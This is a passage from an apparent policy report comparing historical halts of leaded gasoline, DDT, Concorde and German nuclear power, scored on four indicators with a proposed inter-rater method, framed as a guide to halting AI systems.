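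Refiners that used less lead than the limit allowed in 1985 could save the difference and use it through 1987. They saved 10.6 billion grams of lead, which made the transition cheaper. A loophole in the trading rules also let some 600 fuel blenders, mostly large service stations, earn credits to sell by adding alcohol to leaded gasoline, which lowered its average lead content. Their error-filled reports overwhelmed the EPA's computer system. By this stage, though, only small refineries and the makers of lead additives still opposed the phase-down.

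Congress's final ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. The EPA (1996) reported that leaded fuel had made up only 0.6% of gasoline sales the year before, and that the lead in American children's blood had fallen by 70%. The halt was lasting for road vehicles but partial for gasoline as a whole, because aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery and boats could still use leaded fuel.

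Other countries took longer. Algeria, the last to sell leaded gasoline for cars, ran out in July 2021. Less than 20 years earlier, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021).

### Why the second attempt worked

| | 1925 | 1976 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | Low: existing cars ran on ordinary gasoline | High: about 90% of gasoline contained lead | Falling: each year's new cars needed unleaded fuel |
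| Expertise concentration | Very high: the makers paid for most of the research | Lower: the EPA and the National Academy of Sciences had done their own reviews | Low: federal health agencies had strong evidence of harm |
| Public salience | High after the deaths, then fading | Raised by concern about children and paint | Strong enough in 1981–82 to discourage deregulation |
| Veto coalition | Ethyl alone could decide | Additive makers and refiners, with carmakers needing unleaded fuel | Additive makers and small refineries |
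| Outcome | Temporary | Partial | Partial, then lasting for road vehicles from 1996 |

The United States depended on leaded gasoline much more in 1976 than in 1925, yet the second attempt to stop it succeeded, largely because it was spread over many years. Drivers kept their old cars until they wore out, and refiners had years to buy equipment. A one-year deadline in 1973 would have left most of the country's cars without suitable fuel.

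Three other conditions had changed. Federal officials now had the legal power to act without Ethyl's consent, and they could get scientific advice from people the industry didn't pay. The companies had also split, first when carmakers needed unleaded fuel and later when the larger refiners had invested in making it.

Replacing lead was cheap, but refiners had to change how they made gasoline. They made up about a third of the lost octane with other additives and most of the rest by processing oil differently. Even in the 1980s, the real difference in cost between leaded and unleaded gasoline was under two cents a gallon. If it had been fifty cents, the large refiners would probably have stayed in the coalition and the Reagan administration would have had an easier time relaxing the limits.

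Newell and Rogers attribute about 36% of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refineries, and the rest to the replacement of old cars. The rest also depended on government, because the new cars needed unleaded fuel for the converters that the Clean Air Act had made carmakers fit. The 36% is therefore what the refinery limits, a health rule, added to the effect of the converter rule. A cheap substitute made both rules tolerable, but a substitute had been available in some form since the 1920s, when refiners preferred lead because it cost less than alcohol.

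### DDT before the federal ban

DDT became famous in the Second World War for protecting people from typhus and malaria. Farmers then adopted it because it was cheap and kept working long after spraying. Because it persisted, it also built up in the food chain, where it harmed fish and birds.

American use of DDT peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 and had fallen to about 13 million by 1971, according to the EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). The agency attributed the decline to insect resistance, the arrival of better pesticides, public concern and new government restrictions. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed. But the decline began three years before the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, so alarm over the book can't have started it.

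The book turned a specialist worry into a public one. Between 1963 and 1969, four government committees studied DDT, and all recommended phasing it out. Opponents also went to court. The Environmental Defense Fund's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* traces the national ban to a lawsuit that the group's founders brought in Suffolk County, New York, with evidence that ospreys there were failing to breed and that their unhatched eggs contained DDT. The group has an interest in crediting its founders' lawsuit, but it also brought many of the later cases.

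In Wisconsin, opponents of DDT asked the state to rule that it polluted the state's waters. At hearings from December 1968 to May 1969, university scientists described DDT's effects on wildlife, and lawyers for the Environmental Defense Fund cross-examined witnesses who defended the pesticide. The examiner ruled against DDT in 1970. The hearings gave the group's lawyers and scientists practice for the federal case.

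The EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) lists eight states, including Wisconsin and New York, that outlawed DDT except in emergencies, and another 18 that limited it. These were mostly states whose farmers would lose little from the restrictions. Mississippi, Alabama, Georgia and Louisiana had no specific limit, and all four grew cotton, which accounted for over 80% of the DDT still in use.

The federal Agriculture Department regulated pesticides, and it also existed to help farmers. Between 1967 and 1970 it cancelled the registrations that let companies sell DDT for houseflies, gardens, tobacco, livestock and 50 food crops, among other uses, but it still allowed DDT on cotton. This partial halt ended the uses that farmers could most easily do without.

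### A new agency and a hostile finding

In 1970 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Environmental Defense Fund could challenge the Agriculture Department's failure to cancel the remaining DDT registrations, and told the department to reconsider and give its reasons. That December President Nixon moved pesticide regulation to the EPA. The Agriculture Department could still argue for DDT, but a ban no longer required its agreement.

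The new EPA issued cancellation notices for all remaining uses of DDT in January 1971, only after the court ordered it to. Cancellation takes effect slowly because companies can keep selling a pesticide while they appeal. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, could have suspended sales at once by finding that DDT was an imminent hazard, but he refused, and he refused again after the court made him reconsider.

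Thirty-one companies that made DDT products asked for a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972. During the hearing, 125 expert witnesses testified, and the transcript ran to 9,312 pages. On 25 April 1972 the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended withdrawing all the cancellations. He concluded that DDT did not pose a cancer hazard to people and that some uses were still essential.

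Ruckelshaus reviewed the case himself and overruled Sweeney on 14 June, seven weeks later. He cancelled nearly all remaining crop uses of DDT from 31 December, on the grounds that it persisted, spread and built up in the environment, that it had toxic effects, and that less environmentally harmful substitutes were available. The six-month delay gave farmers time to switch. They also needed training, because the main substitutes, organophosphates, were more dangerous to the people spraying them.

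Defenders of DDT have long complained that Ruckelshaus, a political appointee, overruled Sweeney, the examiner who had sat through the hearing. Many cite Sweeney's findings, although *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020) points out that one common citation for them leads only to the federal rules for holding hearings. The complaint has some force, since Ruckelshaus drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. But the law gave him the decision and made Sweeney's findings a recommendation. He also had to weigh damage to wildlife against benefits to farmers, which required both political and scientific judgement.

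Manufacturers sued to overturn the order, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued to extend it. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection* (1973), and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) says the court did so in all respects. The judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported Ruckelshaus, so their ruling doesn't prove that Sweeney was wrong. One company objected late in the case that the EPA had not prepared an environmental impact statement, and the judges remarked that this looked more like a delaying tactic than concern for the environment.

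By June 1972 three of the four indicators favoured a halt to DDT use. Dependency on DDT was low nationally, though higher among southern cotton growers. Expertise was spread among universities, government departments, companies and environmental groups, so no single employer could control the evidence the way Kehoe's backers had. Public attention had lasted a decade, partly because organisations kept bringing lawsuits, although measuring it properly would require opinion polls from the time.

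The veto coalition was the main obstacle, but it was weaker than it looked. It included companies that made DDT products, cotton growers and their allies in the Agriculture Department, but only one company, Montrose Chemical, still manufactured DDT. None of them could block Ruckelshaus without a court's help. Their allies in Congress kept pressing the EPA, and in 1975 the agency had to write a long review of the decision for the House Appropriations Committee, which controlled its budget.

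### Where farmers and foresters had no substitute

The EPA ended the last exceptions for farm use in April 1973, when it also refused a request to use DDT on stored sweet potatoes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973). Within two weeks, it let some farmers use DDT again under a new law. Its decisions over the next two years are a fair test of how much the ban depended on substitutes for DDT.

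| Request | Alternatives, in the EPA's view | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Idaho, against the pea leaf weevil, 1973 and 1974 | None that was practical and effective | Allowed temporarily, with limits on spraying |
| US Forest Service, against the Douglas-fir tussock moth, 1974 | None that was effective | Allowed, after earlier refusals |
| Louisiana, against the tobacco budworm on cotton, 1975 | No new evidence that cotton needed DDT | Refused |

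The agency allowed DDT use where it thought users had no alternative and an economic loss was likely. Louisiana wanted 2.25 million pounds of DDT, nearly a fifth of what the country had been using before the ban, so granting its request would have largely undone the halt for cotton in that state. The ban lasted for nearly all crops but was only partial for DDT as a whole.

Substitutes and insect resistance, which had made DDT less useful, contributed greatly to the ban. Annual use had already fallen by 67 million pounds, and the ban removed the remaining 13 million or so. But this was the DDT that users most wanted to keep. Cotton growers had kept using it through more than a decade of declining overall use, and there is little sign that they would have stopped soon without an order.

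### Exports and the dispute over malaria

Ruckelshaus's order did not cover exports, or uses for public health and quarantine. By 1969, 67% of American DDT production went abroad, much of it for malaria control. Exports were about 35 million pounds in 1972, roughly three times domestic use. Montrose could therefore keep most of its sales even after losing nearly all its American customers.

Critics of the ban argue that it nevertheless caused deaths, in some versions tens of millions. They say the American decision damaged DDT's reputation, so aid agencies became reluctant to pay for it and poor countries gave up the cheapest way to kill mosquitoes indoors. Their best example is South Africa, which replaced DDT with other insecticides in 1996. Mosquitoes resistant to the replacements spread, and malaria cases passed 60,000 in 2000. Cases fell sharply after the country brought DDT back, although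 it introduced a better drug at about the same time.

Defenders of the ban reply that it never applied to malaria control. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts DDT worldwide, also allows its use against disease-carrying insects. They add that malaria was returning before 1972. Sri Lanka reported fewer than 20 cases in 1963, stopped most spraying, and reported more than half a million in 1969. The World Health Organization gave up its global eradication campaign that year, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant. Heavy spraying on farms helped cause that resistance, so a ban on farm use may have kept DDT effective against malaria for longer.

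American DDT exports halved between 1970 and 1972, before the ban took effect, which suggests that demand was falling for other reasons. The claim of tens of millions of deaths seems unsupportable, because it requires blaming one country's farm rule for most of the malaria that followed. Donors' reluctance probably led to some deaths in places where DDT still worked and the alternatives were worse or more expensive, but nobody has separated that effect from the effects of drug resistance, war and collapsing health services.

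Exempting exports and public health uses also made the DDT ban easier to defend. Otherwise, malaria programmes would have had a strong reason to join the cotton growers in fighting Ruckelshaus.

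## Attempts to stop Concorde and German nuclear power

Hardly anyone depended on Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, yet the British government could not get out of building it. Nuclear reactors supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010, but Germany had closed them all by April 2023. A forecast based only on dependency depth would have been wrong in both cases. The difference lay largely in how much withdrawal would cost each government and how much time it gave itself.

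### The treaty without an exit

Britain and France agreed on 29 November 1962 to develop and produce a supersonic airliner, sharing the work, costs and sales revenue equally. None of the seven articles in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) provides for either country to withdraw.

*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) records the recollections of people who had worked on the project. One official had asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, why there was no break clause. Thorneycroft replied that you couldn't begin something so big with the French by assuming you would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that Britain left the clause out because it expected the French to back out. If so, Britain was itself bound by an omission intended to hold France to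 the project.

The engineering advice came mostly from people who wanted to build the aircraft. All the British aircraft and engine makers sat on the committee that recommended it in 1959. Nick Gardner, who later prepared the government's cost estimates, recalled that the committee had no economists. It expected development to cost £75–95 million and airlines to want between 150 and 500 aircraft. Development cost about £1.1 billion, and only the British and French national airlines took any. Ministers also had independent financial advice from the Treasury, which warned them about the risks in 1962, but they went ahead.

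A Labour government took office in October 1964 during an economic crisis and decided within days to cancel Concorde. Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, found out on his third day in the job. On 26 October the government announced that it wanted to re-examine the project urgently, and Jenkins then had to go to Paris to explain.

France refused to cancel Concorde. The British government's lawyers warned that France could sue at the International Court of Justice and might win about £200 million, more than half a percent of Britain's annual output. Denza, who did the research, found that Britain would have to compensate France for its losses. France could then have finished the aircraft and taken all the credit while Britain paid half the bill. *A Treaty too Far*, a history of the episode, recounts the argument that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. In January 1965 the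 British government dropped its attempt to cancel.

The treaty set no penalty for leaving, as Jenkins confirmed to the House of Commons in November 1964 (Hansard, 1964). This probably made the legal threat worse, because ministers had to plan for the most that a court might award, whereas a break clause would have fixed the cost of leaving.

France may have been bluffing. Jenkins later received high-level hints, which he couldn't verify, that the French would have let the project die if Britain had held out a little longer. He thought Britain could have arranged "a quiet funeral" by approaching France privately. Handel Davies, a British official who spoke to his French counterpart at the time, had no doubt that French officials would have gone to court, though he couldn't speak for their ministers. Jenkins was probably right that announcing the decision first made it harder for France to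 agree.

The attempt to stop Concorde shows that lock-in can begin before anyone uses a technology. Strictly, it wasn't an attempt to halt a technology in use, because Concorde did not fly until 1969 and no passenger could lose anything. *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019) notes that 16,000 British workers were building the aircraft by 1969, half of them in Bristol, where the minister for technology, Tony Benn, had his constituency. In March that year, the attorney general still saw a fifty-fifty chance that withdrawal would bring "unacceptable costs".

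British ministers reviewed Concorde every three to six months and kept looking for a way out. Their best legal route was to get France to agree that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Sixteen airlines had once reserved 74 aircraft, but the market collapsed after Pan American dropped out in January 1973. By early 1974, officials from both countries agreed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Even so, in July 1974 the British prime minister and the French president decided in 15 minutes to finish the 16 aircraft already under way and build no more. Britain had failed to cancel Concorde, but the limit kept the fleet too small for many people to come to rely on it.

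### The fight over New York

Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, and its owners wanted to fly it to the United States. Staats (1977), in *The Concorde*, a review for Congress, counted about 3,000 written comments on the proposal, some 2,900 of them against it. The Environmental Protection Agency advised the government to refuse, but the transportation secretary, William Coleman, approved a 16-month trial at Dulles airport near Washington and Kennedy airport in New York. On 11 March 1976 the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy, banned Concorde for up to six months and later extended the ban indefinitely.

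The public cared a good deal about the noise. Dulles received 77 noise complaints in the three years before the trial and 1,762 in the first year of Concorde flights. Concorde caused 79% of the first-year complaints, though it made less than 1% of the airport's take-offs and landings. In New York, the governor and the state legislature both opposed the aircraft.

Staats reported that Concorde would seem twice as loud as a Boeing 707 under the take-off path. In the appeal court's decision on the ban, *British Airways Board v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey*, Kaufman (1977) accepted that Concorde could still meet Kennedy's existing noise limit at the airport's monitoring points by carrying less weight and using runways that sent 98% of departures over water. A federal forecast found that eight Concorde flights a day would raise the number of people in the noisiest zone around Kennedy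 from 112,000 to 114,000.

The Port Authority argued that its limit didn't account for Concorde's low rumble, which rattled houses. By February 1977 its consultant had found a way to compare the vibration with that of other aircraft, but still couldn't predict how much it would annoy people. Developing a way to do so would have taken another six to twelve months and up to $1 million, and the Port Authority never paid for the work.

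It lost the case because of this. Kaufman held that an airport could limit noise but could not ban one aircraft for more than a year and a half without setting a reasonable standard that every aircraft had an equal chance to meet. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and flights to New York began on 22 November 1977, twenty months after the ban.

The attempt to keep Concorde out of New York was blocked even though New Yorkers didn't need the plane, strongly disliked it and had experts who didn't work for its makers. A stricter noise limit for all aircraft might have survived in court. But it could also have excluded older jets such as the 707, and the airlines flying them would have joined the British and French in fighting it.

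### The grounding of 2000

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde burst a tyre while taking off from Paris. Debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the crash killed 113 people. France grounded its Concordes immediately, while British Airways resumed flights within a day or so.

Three weeks later investigators concluded that a burst tyre alone could bring down a Concorde. They recommended that both countries suspend its certificates of airworthiness until engineers had dealt with the risk, and the regulators did so at once, according to *Recommendations* (2022) by BEA, the French accident investigators. The Irish Times' *Single burst tyre confirmed as the `primary cause' of Concorde disaster* reported that the British pilots' union had "serious doubts", because British Airways had already made safety changes that Air France had not, but the union's objection did not delay the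 suspension.

Engineers lined the fuel tanks, protected the wiring near the wheels and fitted tougher tyres. Passengers could fly on Concorde again from 7 November 2001, almost fifteen months after the suspension. The regulators had meant the halt to be temporary and had stated the condition for ending it in their order, so an outsider can tell that the halt succeeded. Outsiders can't judge the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in this way, because the known account of that order included no such condition.

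Only the two airlines lost much from the grounding. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *And then there were none* describes British Airways calling a New York flight back to the gate and moving its 37 passengers to other aircraft. They would have arrived about three and a half hours later than planned. If the activity being measured is crossing the Atlantic, the restored share was close to 1 on the first day.

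Regulators did not need low dependency to ground Concorde, though it made the grounding painless. They have also grounded aircraft that airlines relied on much more. In March 2019 they took nearly 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft out of service within days of a second fatal crash, and kept them on the ground for about twenty months. In both cases the regulator could suspend a certificate the aircraft legally needed to fly. The Concorde grounding is good evidence that this power is valuable, but it does little to show how a government would behave if a shutdown were expensive.

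### Whether the retirement of 2003 was a halt

British Airways and Air France announced on 10 April 2003 that they would retire Concorde that year. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus, which had taken over from the original makers, expected maintenance over the next few years to cost £40 million more than the airlines had planned for. Air France's flights had been about half full before the war in Iraq and were by then a fifth full.

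The airlines first described the retirement as a commercial decision. British Airways' chairman, Lord Marshall, then told The Times that Airbus and Air France had forced it on his company. Airbus would not make parts after October and wanted to move its staff to more profitable aircraft, according to the article reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *Concorde Retirement 2003*. Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic offered to take over British Airways' Concordes for £1, but nobody could keep them flying without Airbus.

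No public body decided to retire Concorde, so its retirement was not a halt. Safety rules did raise Concorde's costs. For example, a new cockpit security door cost $300,000 on a Concorde and as little as $25,000 on a Boeing. But if higher costs were enough to make the retirement a halt, every product that failed after a regulation made it more expensive would count as one too. Including the retirement would also make halts look easier than they are, because companies tend to drop products that have stopped making money, while governments usually have to stop products that somebody still profits from.

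The 1962 treaty, which Britain couldn't escape in 1964, probably couldn't have made France keep supporting Concorde when Britain might have wanted to continue. Jock Lowe, a former Concorde manager at British Airways, argued that the airline should have used the treaty for this purpose. But the treaty covered developing and producing the aircraft, and a minister had told Parliament in 1974 that it contained nothing about one partner continuing alone (Hansard, 1974).

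| | Cancellation, 1964 | New York ban, 1976–77 | Grounding, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | None among passengers, but thousands of jobs | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expertise concentration | High on engineering, lower on costs | Low: federal agencies and the airport had their own experts | Low: public investigators examined the crash |
| Public salience | High, with national pride on Concorde's side | High near airports and mostly hostile | Very high after the crash |
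| Veto coalition | France, the makers and their unions | Two foreign governments, the airlines and federal officials | None able to stop the regulators |
| Outcome | Blocked | Blocked | Temporary, as intended |

### Germany's anti-nuclear movement

In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. The operator never built it. Large protests followed at other sites, and some turned violent.

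Opponents also went to court, where they needed expert witnesses. Most nuclear engineers worked for the industry or for state research centres that promoted it. In 1977 activists and sympathetic scientists therefore founded the Öko-Institut in Freiburg to provide expertise to citizens' groups. In 1980 the institute argued in a study that West Germany could prosper without oil or uranium. The study's title included the word *Energiewende* (energy transition), which the government later adopted for its own policy.

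In 1979 the state of Lower Saxony invited scientists from several countries, including prominent opponents of nuclear power, to debate a planned nuclear waste centre at Gorleben. Its premier then declared that the plan's central reprocessing plant was not politically feasible, although he thought it could be made safe. The critics had not won the technical argument, but the industry could no longer present its own view as the only expert one. Within a few years, a new institute had made expertise less concentrated, while spending a small fraction of what the industry spent.

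The protesters stopped several new plants, but existing ones kept running and others opened until 1989. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of the country, the Social Democrats adopted a policy of leaving nuclear power within ten years. The Greens, who had grown partly out of the protests, were already in parliament. Public attention to Chernobyl faded, but both parties still had the policy when they formed a coalition government in 1998.

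Nuclear power's share of German electricity, rounded, was as follows. The first two figures are for West Germany alone.

| Year | Event | Nuclear share |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Occupation at Wyhl | 7% |
| 1986 | Chernobyl | 29% |
| 2000 | Agreement with the utilities | 29% |
| 2002 | First phase-out law | 28% |
| 2010 | Extension | 22% |
| 2011 | Fukushima and the second phase-out law | 18% |
| 2016 | Constitutional ruling | 13% |
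| 2021 | Settlement with the utilities | 12% |
| 2022 | Decision to delay the last closures | 6% |
| 2023 | Last reactors close in April | 1% |

### The first phase-out and its reversal

The new government negotiated with the utilities before it legislated. Under their June 2000 agreement, each reactor could produce a fixed amount of electricity and then had to close. The amounts totaled about 2,600 terawatt-hours, or roughly fifteen years of output at the rate of the time. The government promised to let the reactors run undisturbed until then, and the utilities accepted a phase-out without compensation. A 2002 law put the terms into effect and banned new plants.

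The government in effect compensated the utilities with extra years of operation. The utilities had already built the reactors, so each extra year was worth a great deal to them. For the government, a slow exit avoided lawsuits and left time to build other power stations.

But the law limited output and set no closing dates. A reactor with 10 terawatt-hours left would use them up in about a year at full power, or two years at half power. An operator that expected a friendlier government could run an old reactor at lower power and wait, and critics accused the utilities of doing this before the 2009 election. The utilities could also move allowances between reactors. Only two reactors had closed under the agreement by the time of the election.

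Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition won that election and in 2010 extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years, introducing a tax on nuclear fuel in exchange. The first phase-out was therefore a partial halt that a later government largely reversed. The utilities had agreed to it, but the parties then in opposition had not, and once in office they had the votes to undo it.

### Fukushima and the second phase-out

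The accident at Japan's Fukushima plant began on 11 March 2011. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extension and announced a three-month shutdown of the oldest reactors. Eight reactors never restarted. An estimated 250,000 people protested across Germany in the following weeks. On 27 March Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens.

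The eight reactors had a capacity of 8.4 gigawatts, about two-fifths of Germany's nuclear capacity. That figure overstates what the country lost that week, because technical faults had already kept two of them mostly out of service since 2007 and 2009. Germany also had plenty of coal and gas plants running below full power.

The expert advice did not compel Merkel to give up nuclear power. The government's Reactor Safety Commission found German plants better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts, though it had concerns about aircraft crashing into some older ones. A separate ethics commission, which included scientists, church leaders and politicians, recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. In June parliament voted for the exit by 513 to 79. The law closed the eight reactors for good and gave each of the other nine a closing date, the last at the end of 2022.

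The fixed dates removed the main weakness of the 2002 law, which was that operators could keep a reactor open longer by running it slowly. Nearly all the main parties also supported the dates, so a new government was much less likely to reverse them.

In 2013, however, a court in Hesse ruled that the state's rushed order in March 2011 to close the utility RWE's Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a proper hearing. The reactors stayed shut anyway because the new law required it.

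### What Germany paid the utilities

Three utilities challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court. In December 2016 the court upheld the phase-out itself and rejected most of their claims. Parliament could end nuclear power early, it held, and owed nothing for the extra years it had granted in 2010 and taken back. But the state did owe the companies something for two kinds of loss:

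- electricity they could have produced under the 2002 law but could no longer produce before the new closing dates
- investments they had made in the months after the 2010 extension because they trusted it

The second kind of loss existed only because the government had reversed its policy twice. Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law failed, and in 2020 the court ordered it to try again. In March 2021 the government and the companies settled on about €2.43 billion in compensation.

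| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, had also sued Germany for more than €4 billion before an international tribunal under an investment treaty. The settlement ended that case as well.

Compensation can't explain why the utilities failed to stop the law, since it came ten years later. But it ended a dispute that could have continued and given later governments a reason to reconsider. The sum was modest, at about €29 for each person in Germany. Britain faced an uncertain claim under a treaty in 1964 and abandoned its plan to cancel Concorde, while Germany faced a larger one in cash terms but closed the reactors and argued about compensation afterwards. Germany was richer, and its parliament was almost united behind the decision. It could also close the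 reactors under its own law whatever the tribunal decided.

The owners had other reasons not to fight harder. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the closures up to 2017 cut operating profits from nuclear plants by $1.6 billion a year but raised profits at coal plants by about $0.7 billion. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants. The new fuel tax would also have taken much of the profit from running the reactors longer. The Constitutional Court struck down that tax in 2017, and the companies got back more than €6 billion, but nobody could count on that in 2011.

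### The delay to April 2023

By 2022 only three reactors were still running. Russia had invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries to Germany, and electricity prices rose steeply. The Greens wanted to close the reactors on schedule or hold two in reserve, while the Free Democrats, their coalition partners, wanted all three to run for longer. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered his ministers to prepare a law letting all three run until 15 April 2023, and the reactors closed that day.

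Germany's last reactors closed three and a half months late, during the country's worst energy crisis in decades. The phase-out went ahead even though it had lost majority support. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which more than 81% of German residents favoured it, but in an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59% thought the final closure was wrong. By then the operators had spent a decade preparing to close. They had ordered no new fuel, planned for their staff to retire or move to dismantling work, and skipped a major safety review that longer operation would have required. The extension law did not allow new fuel either, so the reactors could only use up what they had.

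Lock-in normally makes a technology harder to abandon, but in Germany years of investment in the nuclear phase-out made the phase-out harder to reverse. A halt with a long schedule is exposed to more elections and crises, but if it lasts long enough, people base their plans on it.

| | First phase-out, 2000–02 | Shutdown of March 2011 | Law of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | High, at nearly 30% of electricity | Moderate, with spare plants available | High at first, then falling with each closure |
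| Expertise concentration | Low | Low | Low |
| Public salience | Moderate, with two parties committed | Very high | Very high in 2011, lower later |
| Veto coalition | Utilities consented, but the opposition did not | Utilities and some states, with little time to organise | Utilities, with almost no allies in parliament |
| Outcome | Partial, then largely reversed | Lasting for eight reactors | Lasting |

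### The cost in money and lives

A successful halt isn't necessarily a good decision. Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost of the German phase-out by comparing what happened from 2011 to 2017 with what would probably have happened if the ten reactors that closed in that period had kept running.

They first trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions. They then ran it with and without the closures. The difference between the two runs gave the extra output of each coal and gas plant, which they used to work out the extra pollution. They then calculated the extra deaths using other researchers' estimates of the harm done by European coal plants.

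The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, with most of the rest coming from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The study's main results were:

| Effect | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Extra deaths from air pollution | More than 1,100 |
| Value placed on those deaths | $8.7 billion |
| Extra carbon dioxide | 36 million tonnes |
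| Value placed on the carbon dioxide | $1.8 billion |
| Total cost, including more expensive generation | About $12 billion |

The money figure depends heavily on valuing each death at $7.9 million, and the number of deaths is also uncertain. When the researchers used readings from air-quality monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths came to $4.3 billion, about half as much, though they considered the emissions method more complete. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the journal version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*.

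Defenders of the phase-out often reply that wind and solar power replaced the reactors. Germany's renewable capacity did more than double between 2010 and 2017, and its coal plants produced about as much at the end as at the start. But this doesn't rebut the study, which compares the phase-out with keeping the reactors open. In that case, much of the same wind and solar power would have replaced coal.

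A better reply is that Germany might have built less renewable power without the phase-out. After Fukushima it raised its renewables target for 2020 from 30% to 35% of electricity. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that 30 terawatt-hours of renewable output in 2017 resulted from the phase-out, which they regard as an upper limit. If that is right, renewables built because of the phase-out replaced more than half of the lost nuclear electricity, at least by the end of the period. The carbon estimate is also open to challenge, because the EU caps emissions from power stations. Some of Germany's extra emissions may therefore have meant fewer elsewhere, though the cap doesn't help people who live near a coal plant.

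The phase-out also reduced the risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates of Fukushima's cost as high as about $750 billion. Avoiding accidents would justify even the low figure of €3 billion a year only if the ten closed reactors would otherwise have caused one that expensive about every 220 years. The world's reactors have had two disasters on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation, which implies one about every thousand years for ten reactors. The estimate is crude, since two accidents are a tiny sample and some people will reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. Still, it supports the conclusion that closing coal plants first would have saved lives.

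Higher electricity prices and deaths from pollution did little to stop the phase-out because the people affected had little reason to oppose it. The closures raised wholesale electricity prices by about 3.9%, but wholesale prices made up only a quarter of what households paid, so a typical bill rose by about 1%. Nobody who died from the extra pollution could have known that the phase-out was the cause, and their families had no reason to organise against it. A measure of veto coalitions would not have counted the victims or their families.

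### How a long schedule reduced dependence

Closing all 17 reactors in March 2011 would have caused Germany serious problems. The law instead spread the closures over more than a decade, and the largest step removed just under 5% of the country's generating capacity. Each later step was smaller relative to the supply of other electricity, which kept growing. The last three reactors provided about 6% of Germany's electricity in their final full year.

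Nuclear power's share of German electricity in 2010 was therefore a poor guide to dependency depth, just as adoption figures are for AI. Households did not care which plant their electricity came from, so any power station on the grid was a substitute. Without a substitute, a long schedule would have helped much less, because somebody would still have had to build one.

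## Scoring the cases and testing the indicators

With hindsight, almost any indicator can seem to explain why Germany could close its reactors and New York could not keep Concorde out. So a fair test needs rules written down before anyone compares the indicators with the outcomes.

### How to score an attempt

The scorers first agree on what low, medium and high mean.

| Indicator | Low | Medium | High |
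|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | Nearly all users have a substitute to hand | Most users would manage, at noticeable cost | A sudden stop would cause serious shortages |
| Expertise concentration | Plenty of qualified people have no tie to the makers | The makers' people dominate at least one important question | Nearly all qualified people work for the makers or take their money |
| Public salience | Few people outside the field follow the issue | The issue is often in the news but rarely a main concern | The issue leads the news or affects elections |
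| Veto coalition | Opponents can only complain or ask for money | Opponents can delay or weaken the halt, or persuade a court to stop it | Opponents can stop or undo the halt themselves |

Scorers rate dependency as if the system stopped suddenly, whatever deadline the government chose. If they lowered the score for a long deadline, nobody could tell whether low dependency or the extra time had made the halt possible.

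Scorers should use only what people knew at the time. For New York's ban on Concorde, they should use letters, newspapers and official reports from before March 1976, not the 1977 court ruling. Ideally a third person compiles the documents and removes anything that reveals the outcome, although most scorers will already know some outcomes, such as the end of leaded gasoline in cars.

Two people then score every attempt separately and measure how well they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

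κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two scorers agree on 36 of 48 scores, or 75%. If both used the three scores equally often, they would agree by chance a third of the time, and kappa would be about 0.63, which most researchers would accept. But if both gave "low" 80% of the time and the other two scores 10% each, they would agree by chance 66% of the time, and kappa would be only 0.26. The scorers should calculate kappa for each indicator separately. If it is poor for one indicator, they need to rewrite the definition and test it on attempts they haven't yet scored.

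### Twelve attempts from the four histories

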